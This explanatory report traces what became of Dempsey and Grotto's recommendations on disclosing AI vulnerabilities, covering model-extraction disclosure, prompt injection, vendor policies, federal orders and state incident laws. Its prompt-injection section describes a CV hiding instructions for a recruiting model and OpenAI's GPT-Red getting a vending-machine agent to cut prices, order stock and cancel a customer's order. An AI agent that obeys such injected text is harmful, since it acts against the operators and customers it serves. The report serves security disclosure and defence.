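Dempsey (2023), in *Addressing the Security Risks of AI*, recalls asking the participants whether the danger to real systems was only theoretical. Everyone from industry and government said it was real, though some added that attackers seldom needed to attack the AI because they still had so many easier targets. Dempsey also stresses that organisations rarely tell others about the flaws they find or the attacks they see.

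### A flaw that vendors could address

Some flaws in models can be remedied outside the model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed that outsiders could recover one layer of a commercial language model through its API, the interface that lets other programs use it. The attack depended on two optional settings in the API.

Carlini and colleagues followed the usual practice of coordinated disclosure. They told every service they knew to be vulnerable and sent advance copies of the paper to others that might be. They obtained OpenAI's approval before extracting parameters from its models, deleted the data afterwards, and left out the size of the newer models at OpenAI's request. They published only after OpenAI and Google had changed their APIs to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. The wait achieved its purpose even though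 nobody had to retrain a model.

The case was unusually easy in some respects. Most of the authors worked at Google DeepMind and one worked at OpenAI, so they had better access to the vendors than most finders do. They also saw no immediate practical consequences from the loss of the single layer. Another team discovered the same vulnerability independently, which illustrates why a long wait is risky. The defences also made the service less open to researchers, who had used one of the settings for legitimate work such as controlling what a model writes.

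Still, the case shows that a vendor can be able to address a flaw in the service around a model even when it cannot remove the flaw from the model itself. A finder often cannot know in advance whether the vendor has this option. This is a good reason to tell the vendor first, even when the flaw looks unfixable, and to decide how long to wait after the vendor has replied.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is a harder case. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why it may never be completely fixed. Programmers can prevent SQL injection, the kind of database attack that NVIDIA used as a comparison, by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model has no such separation because it receives the developer's instructions and everything else as one sequence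 of text and predicts what comes next. A model assessing a CV for a recruiter may therefore obey an instruction that the applicant has hidden in it.

David C considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it leads developers to expect an equally reliable fix. The NCSC post recommends limiting the damage instead. A model that reads text from a stranger should have no more privileges than the stranger, and ordinary software should restrict what the model can do. Developers should also log the model's actions and distrust products marketed as able to stop prompt injection. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it. Dempsey and Grotto reached a similar conclusion about vulnerable models in 2021.

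The NCSC has continued to recommend controls of this kind. In August 2026 it urged organisations to isolate AI agents, supervise them and strictly limit their access, according to Mascellino's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (2026).

Others agree that the problem remains open. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes ongoing work to find and patch attacks on the company's AI browser before criminals use them. In that post, OpenAI admits that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Poireault's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Ariel Fogel of OWASP, an organisation that publishes software security guidance, called it an "unresolved problem".

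However, mitigation has improved a great deal. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model it trained to attack its other models so that they could learn to resist. GPT-5.6 Sol, released that summer, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. One kind of attack that had succeeded more than 95% of the time against the earlier GPT-5.1 now succeeded less than 10% of the time. OpenAI found no loss of ordinary capabilities, so making a model more secure doesn't always make it worse at its ordinary work, as happened with the image classifier.

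But a failure rate of 0.05% is one in 2,000. If each attempt independently had that chance of succeeding, an attacker who made 2,000 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The figure also comes from attacks by the model GPT-5.6 had trained against, and OpenAI kept finding new threats as it scaled up the training. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports higher success rates for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content, which is how a stranger would usually reach an AI agent.

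OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on a vending machine in its office, run by an AI agent from the company Andon Labs. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then attacked the real machine. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order another item worth over $100 to sell at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. This weakens Lohn and Hoffman's case that publishing working demonstrations is fairly safe, because an attack developed in a simulation worked on a real product.

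OpenAI reported the flaws, and new safeguards were being tested when it published the results. The report was useful even without a fix for prompt injection, because a vending machine can have a minimum price for each item that no message to the agent can change.

### Flaws that many models share

Coordinated disclosure is simplest when one vendor is responsible for the flaw. Dempsey and Grotto point out that an attack developed against one model often works on others, so a finder who tells only one vendor leaves the other vendors exposed. Widely used algorithms have no owner, so it is unclear whom to tell first about a flaw in one.

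Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes a proposal for this problem by Shayne Longpre, Ruth Appel, Percy Liang and colleagues. They call such flaws "transferable" because systems trained on similar data or built in similar ways may share them. A Disclosure Coordination Center would pass information between AI companies and keep a public record of known flaws and what developers had done about them. People who find flaws would use a standard report form, which would make it easier to reproduce the flaws and decide which are urgent. Companies would promise not to sue good-faith testers or ban their accounts.

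In the camera example, the centre could warn other makers of image classifiers while the first vendor was still working on mitigations. Finders could also report flaws to the centre instead of using the two routes that Longpre describes, a private email that may have no effect or a public complaint on social media. But each additional company that hears of an unpublished flaw makes a leak more likely, so the centre would have to choose whom to tell and when.

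CERT/CC has brokered disclosures for decades, so a new centre needs a further justification. Longpre and colleagues would include problems that no attacker exploits and that security coordinators do not usually handle, such as invented facts and racial bias in medical imaging. For security flaws alone, an existing coordinator could do much of the work if it had staff who understood machine learning. In April 2025 Longpre's team was planning a prototype website for reports and discussing a pilot of the centre with possible partners.

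## The recommendations to government and companies, and what became of them

Dempsey and Grotto addressed most of their recommendations to the federal government, which could extend vulnerability disclosure to AI in its own systems and then influence companies through its purchases and standards. They also asked companies to extend their own disclosure policies to AI.

| What they asked for | Of whom | What happened by late 2026 |
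|---|---|---|
| Carry out Executive Order 13960 on trustworthy AI and join it to the work on cybersecurity | Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | Partly done. OMB issued rules on agencies' use of AI in 2024 and replaced them in 2025. |
| Declare that directive BOD 20-01 covers AI, and study what is different about disclosing AI flaws | Department of Homeland Security | Done indirectly. Its cybersecurity agency, CISA, applied existing practices to AI in 2023, and a 2025 order told the department to manage AI flaws through existing processes. |
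| Name AI in guidance on the software supply chain | NIST | Done in 2024, mainly for generative AI and other large models. |
| Name AI in guidance on vulnerability disclosure | NIST | The 2023 guidance covers all software, but its statement of scope does not name AI. |
| Treat AI risk as an extension of digital risk | NIST | Partly done. NIST wrote a separate AI framework in 2023 but advised organisations to manage AI risk together with other risks. |
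| Widen the taxonomy of attacks on ML to the whole system | NIST | Partly done in 2024 and 2025. |
| List pre-trained models in software bills of materials | The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency (NTIA) and others | CISA supported listing models and data in 2023. Guidance with G7 partners reportedly followed by May 2026. |
| Fund research or convene a working group on managing AI flaws without CVE IDs | Federal government | The 2025 and 2026 executive orders on AI security do not provide for this. |
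| Cover AI in disclosure policies and provide enough staff | Companies that develop or use AI | Of 264 AI vendors, 64% had a way to report flaws and 18% mentioned AI. |

### Orders and directives to agencies

In Executive Order 13960 of December 2020, President Trump told agencies to protect their AI against "adversarial manipulation" and to review the systems they already used. OMB had until 1 June 2021 to publish a roadmap for its guidance but had published nothing by November, when Dempsey and Grotto asked it to follow through. They read the order as requiring agencies to examine every AI system already in use and either address its vulnerabilities or stop using it.

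OMB's current rules, in memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025, offer a similar choice. Agencies must test "high-impact" AI before using it, monitor it afterwards, and stop using it if it does not meet minimum standards. Dempsey and Grotto wanted agencies to examine all AI, but these rules cover only AI that strongly affects matters such as people's rights or safety.

BOD 20-01, a 2020 directive, required federal agencies to have vulnerability disclosure policies. Within two years, each agency's policy had to cover every system reachable over the internet. The directive defines a vulnerability as a weakness in an information system, which Dempsey and Grotto thought plainly included AI. They wanted Homeland Security to say so because they feared that agencies would handle AI separately. Such a statement would have made clear that the directive covers public chatbots, but it would have made less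 difference to models on internal networks, which agencies' policies do not have to cover.

CISA's position on AI has been close to the paper's. In August 2023, Lai and Spring wrote on the agency's blog, in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, that existing practices for managing vulnerabilities should apply to AI. They added that attacks specific to AI matter mainly when the rest of the system is secure. An attacker who wants to change a model's output can trick the model or break into the computer that runs it.

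Jonathan Spring, who co-wrote the post, had commented on a draft of Dempsey and Grotto's paper. But Dempsey and Grotto had also relied on his earlier research on CVE IDs, so his connection to the paper doesn't show that it influenced CISA.

Three months later, CISA (2023) published a roadmap with a more practical plan. The agency would take an AI vulnerability through the coordinated disclosure process as a test, and it wanted outsiders to understand how such flaws fit in. It has since archived the roadmap. Its later *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which CISA describes as a guide to voluntary information sharing, also relies on existing channels. It directs organisations to report AI vulnerabilities through CISA's ordinary web pages, according to Information Security Media Group, and urges them to publish disclosure policies that explain which tests they allow.

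The closest match to the paper's main recommendation came in June 2025, when President Trump issued Executive Order 14306, published in the Federal Register as *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025). The order gave the heads of the defence and homeland security departments and the Director of National Intelligence until 1 November 2025 to bring "AI software vulnerabilities and compromises" into their agencies' existing vulnerability management. They also had to share indicators of compromise for AI systems, which are traces that help defenders recognise an attack.

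The order treats AI as software and uses existing processes, as Dempsey and Grotto had wanted. However, its requirement applies to only three officials, and the order exempts national security systems. Two of the three oversee defence and intelligence, so the exemption probably excludes many of the systems that foreign attackers would most want to reach.

BOD 26-04, which CISA (2026) issued in June 2026, shows how agencies might prioritize AI flaws if they handled them like other security flaws. It requires agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer lower-risk ones. Agencies have three days to fix the most dangerous flaws, according to Nextgov's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* (2026). ExecutiveGov lists the four criteria for urgency: whether the system is publicly exposed, whether attackers are known to have used the flaw, whether they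 can fully automate the attack, and how much control they would gain. The directive replaced two older ones on patching but left BOD 20-01 in place.

Under these criteria, many ML flaws would probably be low priorities. Someone who fools a public image classifier may be able to automate the attack but gains no control over the computer that runs it. The harm comes from the wrong answer, and its seriousness depends on what the classifier is used for. CISA's reason for the directive was that AI services can help attackers find and exploit flaws.

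### NIST's guidance

NIST completed its disclosure guidance, *Recommendations for Federal Vulnerability Disclosure Guidelines* (Schaffer, Mell and colleagues, 2023), in May 2023. It applies to all software, hardware and digital services under federal control, which is broad enough to include AI. Like the law behind the guidance, its summary names Internet of Things devices, but the summary does not mention AI, so readers may be unsure whether the guidance covers trained models.

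Schaffer and colleagues recommended placing disclosure offices close to the systems they serve, with a central group to coordinate between agencies. This could help with AI, because those offices are more likely to know which systems contain a model. NIST may not revise the guidance soon. Its project page, *Vulnerability Disclosure Guidelines*, says that the project lead has left and that replies may be slow.

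On supply-chain security, NIST did what Dempsey and Grotto had asked. In July 2024, it published SP 800-218A, which adds practices for generative AI and other large general-purpose models to the Secure Software Development Framework, the basis of its advice to software producers. One of these practices is to cover flaws in AI models in an organisation's policies on vulnerability disclosure and remediation. President Biden had ordered the addition in October 2023, so the paper may have played no part in it. SP 800-218A concentrates on large models, whereas the email filter and the antivirus product in which researchers had reported flaws by 2021 used more specialised ones.

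Dempsey and Grotto expected guidance to matter most once the government wrote it into contracts with software suppliers. In January 2025, President Biden complained in Executive Order 14144 that some suppliers promised to follow security practices "yet do not fix well-known exploitable vulnerabilities" (Federal Register, 2025), and he wanted stronger assurance that suppliers kept such promises. Trump's June order removed that part of the text but kept NIST working on the framework and told it to publish an update. Suppliers may get better advice about AI while the government does less to check that they follow it.

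NIST only partly followed the recommendation to treat AI risk as an extension of digital risk. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is a separate document with its own vocabulary and an appendix on how AI risks differ from those of traditional software. But NIST advises organisations to manage AI risks together with cybersecurity and privacy risks. CISA's roadmap shows how this can work, with a plan to add the framework to the agency's existing security guidance for power companies, hospitals and other critical infrastructure.

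NIST also expanded its taxonomy of attacks. Dempsey and Grotto had criticised a draft for covering only attacks unique to ML, even though an intruder might also exploit the ordinary software around a model. NIST published the final version, AI 100-2, in January 2024 and updated it in March 2025. It now includes attacks on generative AI and on the supply chain, such as tampering with a model before a customer downloads it. It still mainly covers attacks on machine learning, so a security team would need other sources for the rest of the system.

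### Lists of components and flaws without numbers

A software bill of materials is a formal list of the components in a piece of software. When someone discovers a flaw in one component, users can check the list to see whether their software contains that component. NTIA published minimum requirements for these lists in July 2021, but Dempsey and Grotto noted that it had apparently not written them with AI in mind.

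They asked that the lists include pre-trained models, which developers download and adapt instead of building their own. Suppose a company adapts a downloaded image model for a security camera, and someone later finds that the original model fails to detect anyone carrying a certain symbol. The adapted model may have the same flaw. Buyers could learn this from the list, even if the company had described the model as its own work.

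Training data is harder to list. NTIA's requirements describe software as a tree of components that can contain smaller components. A pre-trained model fits into this tree, but a dataset shapes the model without being part of the finished program. Dempsey and Grotto thought the data mattered too, because anyone judging a model's vulnerability would want to know what data it was trained on.

Lai and Spring later recommended listing both models and data. In its roadmap, CISA planned to check whether the existing formats and tools could cover AI. According to a news post under home.social's *#cisa* tag, CISA and its G7 partners had released guidance on bills of materials for AI by May 2026.

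Software can match such lists to known flaws most easily when each flaw has a CVE ID. Since many AI flaws might never receive one, Dempsey and Grotto suggested that the government fund research or convene a working group on routine ways to manage them without CVE IDs. CISA instead tried to bring AI flaws into the CVE system. Its roadmap proposed adding them to the National Vulnerability Database, and Lai and Spring wanted AI engineers to adopt CVE IDs.

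In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs OMB to look for grant money for "advanced AI vulnerability detection". The rest of the order suggests that this phrase means using AI to find flaws in software, though it could also mean finding flaws in AI.

The same order creates a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate to find software flaws and distribute patches. AI flaws could qualify if officials treat AI as software, but the clearinghouse would be less helpful for flaws that have no patch.

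### What AI vendors did

The best evidence about companies comes from Piao, Li and Woods (2025), *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. They identified 264 companies from the research firm Gartner's lists of products in nine AI categories. For each company, they searched bug bounty platforms, the company's website and the standard file in which websites publish security contacts. They found 168 sets of policies or contact details. Two researchers independently classified a sample of the passages about AI and agreed closely. The team then traced earlier versions of the policies through the Internet Archive.

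Piao and colleagues found that 40% of the 264 vendors paid for reports, 16% had a disclosure policy without payment, about 8% gave only a contact address, and 36% had no channel at all. Only 18% mentioned AI security issues. They reported the same 36% and 18% in the final version, for the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

Of the companies that provide models, 48% mentioned AI vulnerabilities and only 8% had no channel, whereas 68% of data science and machine learning platforms had none. Piao and colleagues suggest that attackers may find these platforms harder to reach than a public chatbot. However, other companies use them to build models, so a flaw in one platform could affect many products.

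Few vendors had mentioned AI in their vulnerability disclosure policies when Dempsey and Grotto made their recommendation. The travel website Tripadvisor was the first, in 2018, when it excluded its AI product from its policy. Only two more vendors had followed by the end of 2021. About 70% of the AI-related policy changes came in 2023 and 2024, after the release of ChatGPT, so chatbots are a more likely cause than the paper.

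Some vendors that mentioned AI accepted only certain kinds of report about it, and seven refused them all. Those that accepted some reports were most receptive when a policy described the harm in ordinary security terms. All nine policies that mentioned access to other people's data accepted reports of it, and all eight that mentioned unauthorised actions accepted reports of those. Ten of 14 accepted reports of prompt injection, but only three of 11 accepted reports of jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to ignore its safety rules. Google explained that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. OpenAI said that such model problems "cannot be fixed directly".

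These results support Dempsey and Grotto's view that AI flaws fit existing policies when they harm confidentiality or integrity. They also show that acceptance depends heavily on how a report describes the flaw. An attacker might use the same hidden instruction to make a model write something offensive or to steal a customer's files, and a vendor could reject a report of the first use but accept a report of the second. Some percentages in the study rest on very few policies. For example, the 80% acceptance rate for evasion attacks means four policies out of five.

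Another 115 vendors had a way to report flaws but did not address AI in their own policies, though they may still accept reports about it. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, had no AI terms in its policy but had fixed a flaw that let attackers run their own code through prompt injection. Dempsey and Grotto were right that a general policy can cover AI, but someone who finds an AI flaw cannot tell from Cursor's policy whether the company will accept a report about it.

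Many vendors also build their products on another company's model. The finder may not know whose model it is, and the vendor may be unable to change it. Piao and colleagues recommend that these vendors forward reports to the model's provider or name the provider so that finders can report to it directly.

The study gives only indirect evidence about staffing. Of the policies that mentioned AI, 65% committed to response times, compared with 31% of the others. This suggests better preparation, but an organisation can publish a deadline without having the staff to meet it. The study also leaves out organisations that only use AI, such as a bank that buys a fraud detector, although Dempsey and Grotto wanted these to have policies too.

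### Legal protection for researchers

People who test AI systems without permission face the same legal risk as other security researchers. In 2017, the Justice Department published advice on writing disclosure policies that remove this risk for anyone who follows them. According to Dempsey and Grotto, the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States* largely ended the fear that breaking a website's terms of service was itself a crime. The ruling matters for ML because outsiders often test a model through an ordinary customer account. In 2022, the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but that policy does not stop a company from suing a researcher or closing the researcher's account.

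Researchers have firmer assurances when they test federal systems. BOD 20-01 requires each agency to commit not to recommend or pursue legal action, according to HackerOne's *CISA Binding Operational Directive 20-01*. CISA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template* provides wording for this promise and strongly recommends that agencies use it unchanged.

Companies decide for themselves whether to offer researchers some legal protection through a safe harbour clause. Piao and colleagues found such a clause in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of the others. The companies that mention AI tend to have more detailed policies, so adding a sentence about AI would not by itself protect anyone. The rules can also be vague. One policy prohibited "any actions that could potentially harm our LLM systems", which a cautious researcher might take to rule out most useful tests.

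Permission has become more important since June 2026. In Executive Order 14409, Trump told the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers illegally. The order is aimed at criminals, but it has no exception for research, and many researchers now use AI to look for flaws. A vendor's written permission is their clearest evidence that their access was authorised.

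### State laws on AI incidents

Dempsey and Grotto warned against a separate body of AI rules, but California and New York have since adopted laws specifically for large AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

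An incident is something that has happened, while a vulnerability is a weakness that may never have been exploited. If a researcher finds a way to make a model reveal dangerous instructions that its developer meant to block, the two can handle the flaw through coordinated disclosure, for which these state laws set no deadline. If someone later uses the flaw to cause a disaster that meets the legal definition of a critical safety incident, the developer must report the incident to the state, whether or not it has a fix.

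California's definition of a reportable incident is narrow. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, counts only if it leads to death or injury. Most of the flaws that Dempsey and Grotto discuss would therefore never be reported to the state. California also exempts the reports from its public records law, so they do little to warn customers. The state's whistleblower protections cover certain employees of AI developers but do not give outside researchers permission to test a model.

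The laws conflict with the advice in Dempsey and Grotto's paper less than one might expect. Dempsey and Grotto accepted separate rules where AI creates a real gap, provided those rules included cybersecurity. California's law also covers dangers that involve no outside attacker, such as a developer losing control of a model, which ordinary vulnerability policies were not designed to handle. It includes cybersecurity too, since it requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased models from theft.

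If an intruder steals a model and customer records in the same attack, the developer may still have to report to different officials under different definitions and deadlines. Executive Order 14306 avoids some of this duplication within the three federal agencies by putting AI vulnerabilities and AI compromises into the same existing process. The White House also wants a single national policy in place of differing state laws, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Order Creates Voluntary AI Framework for Developers*, but Congress had not passed one when the June 2026 order came out.
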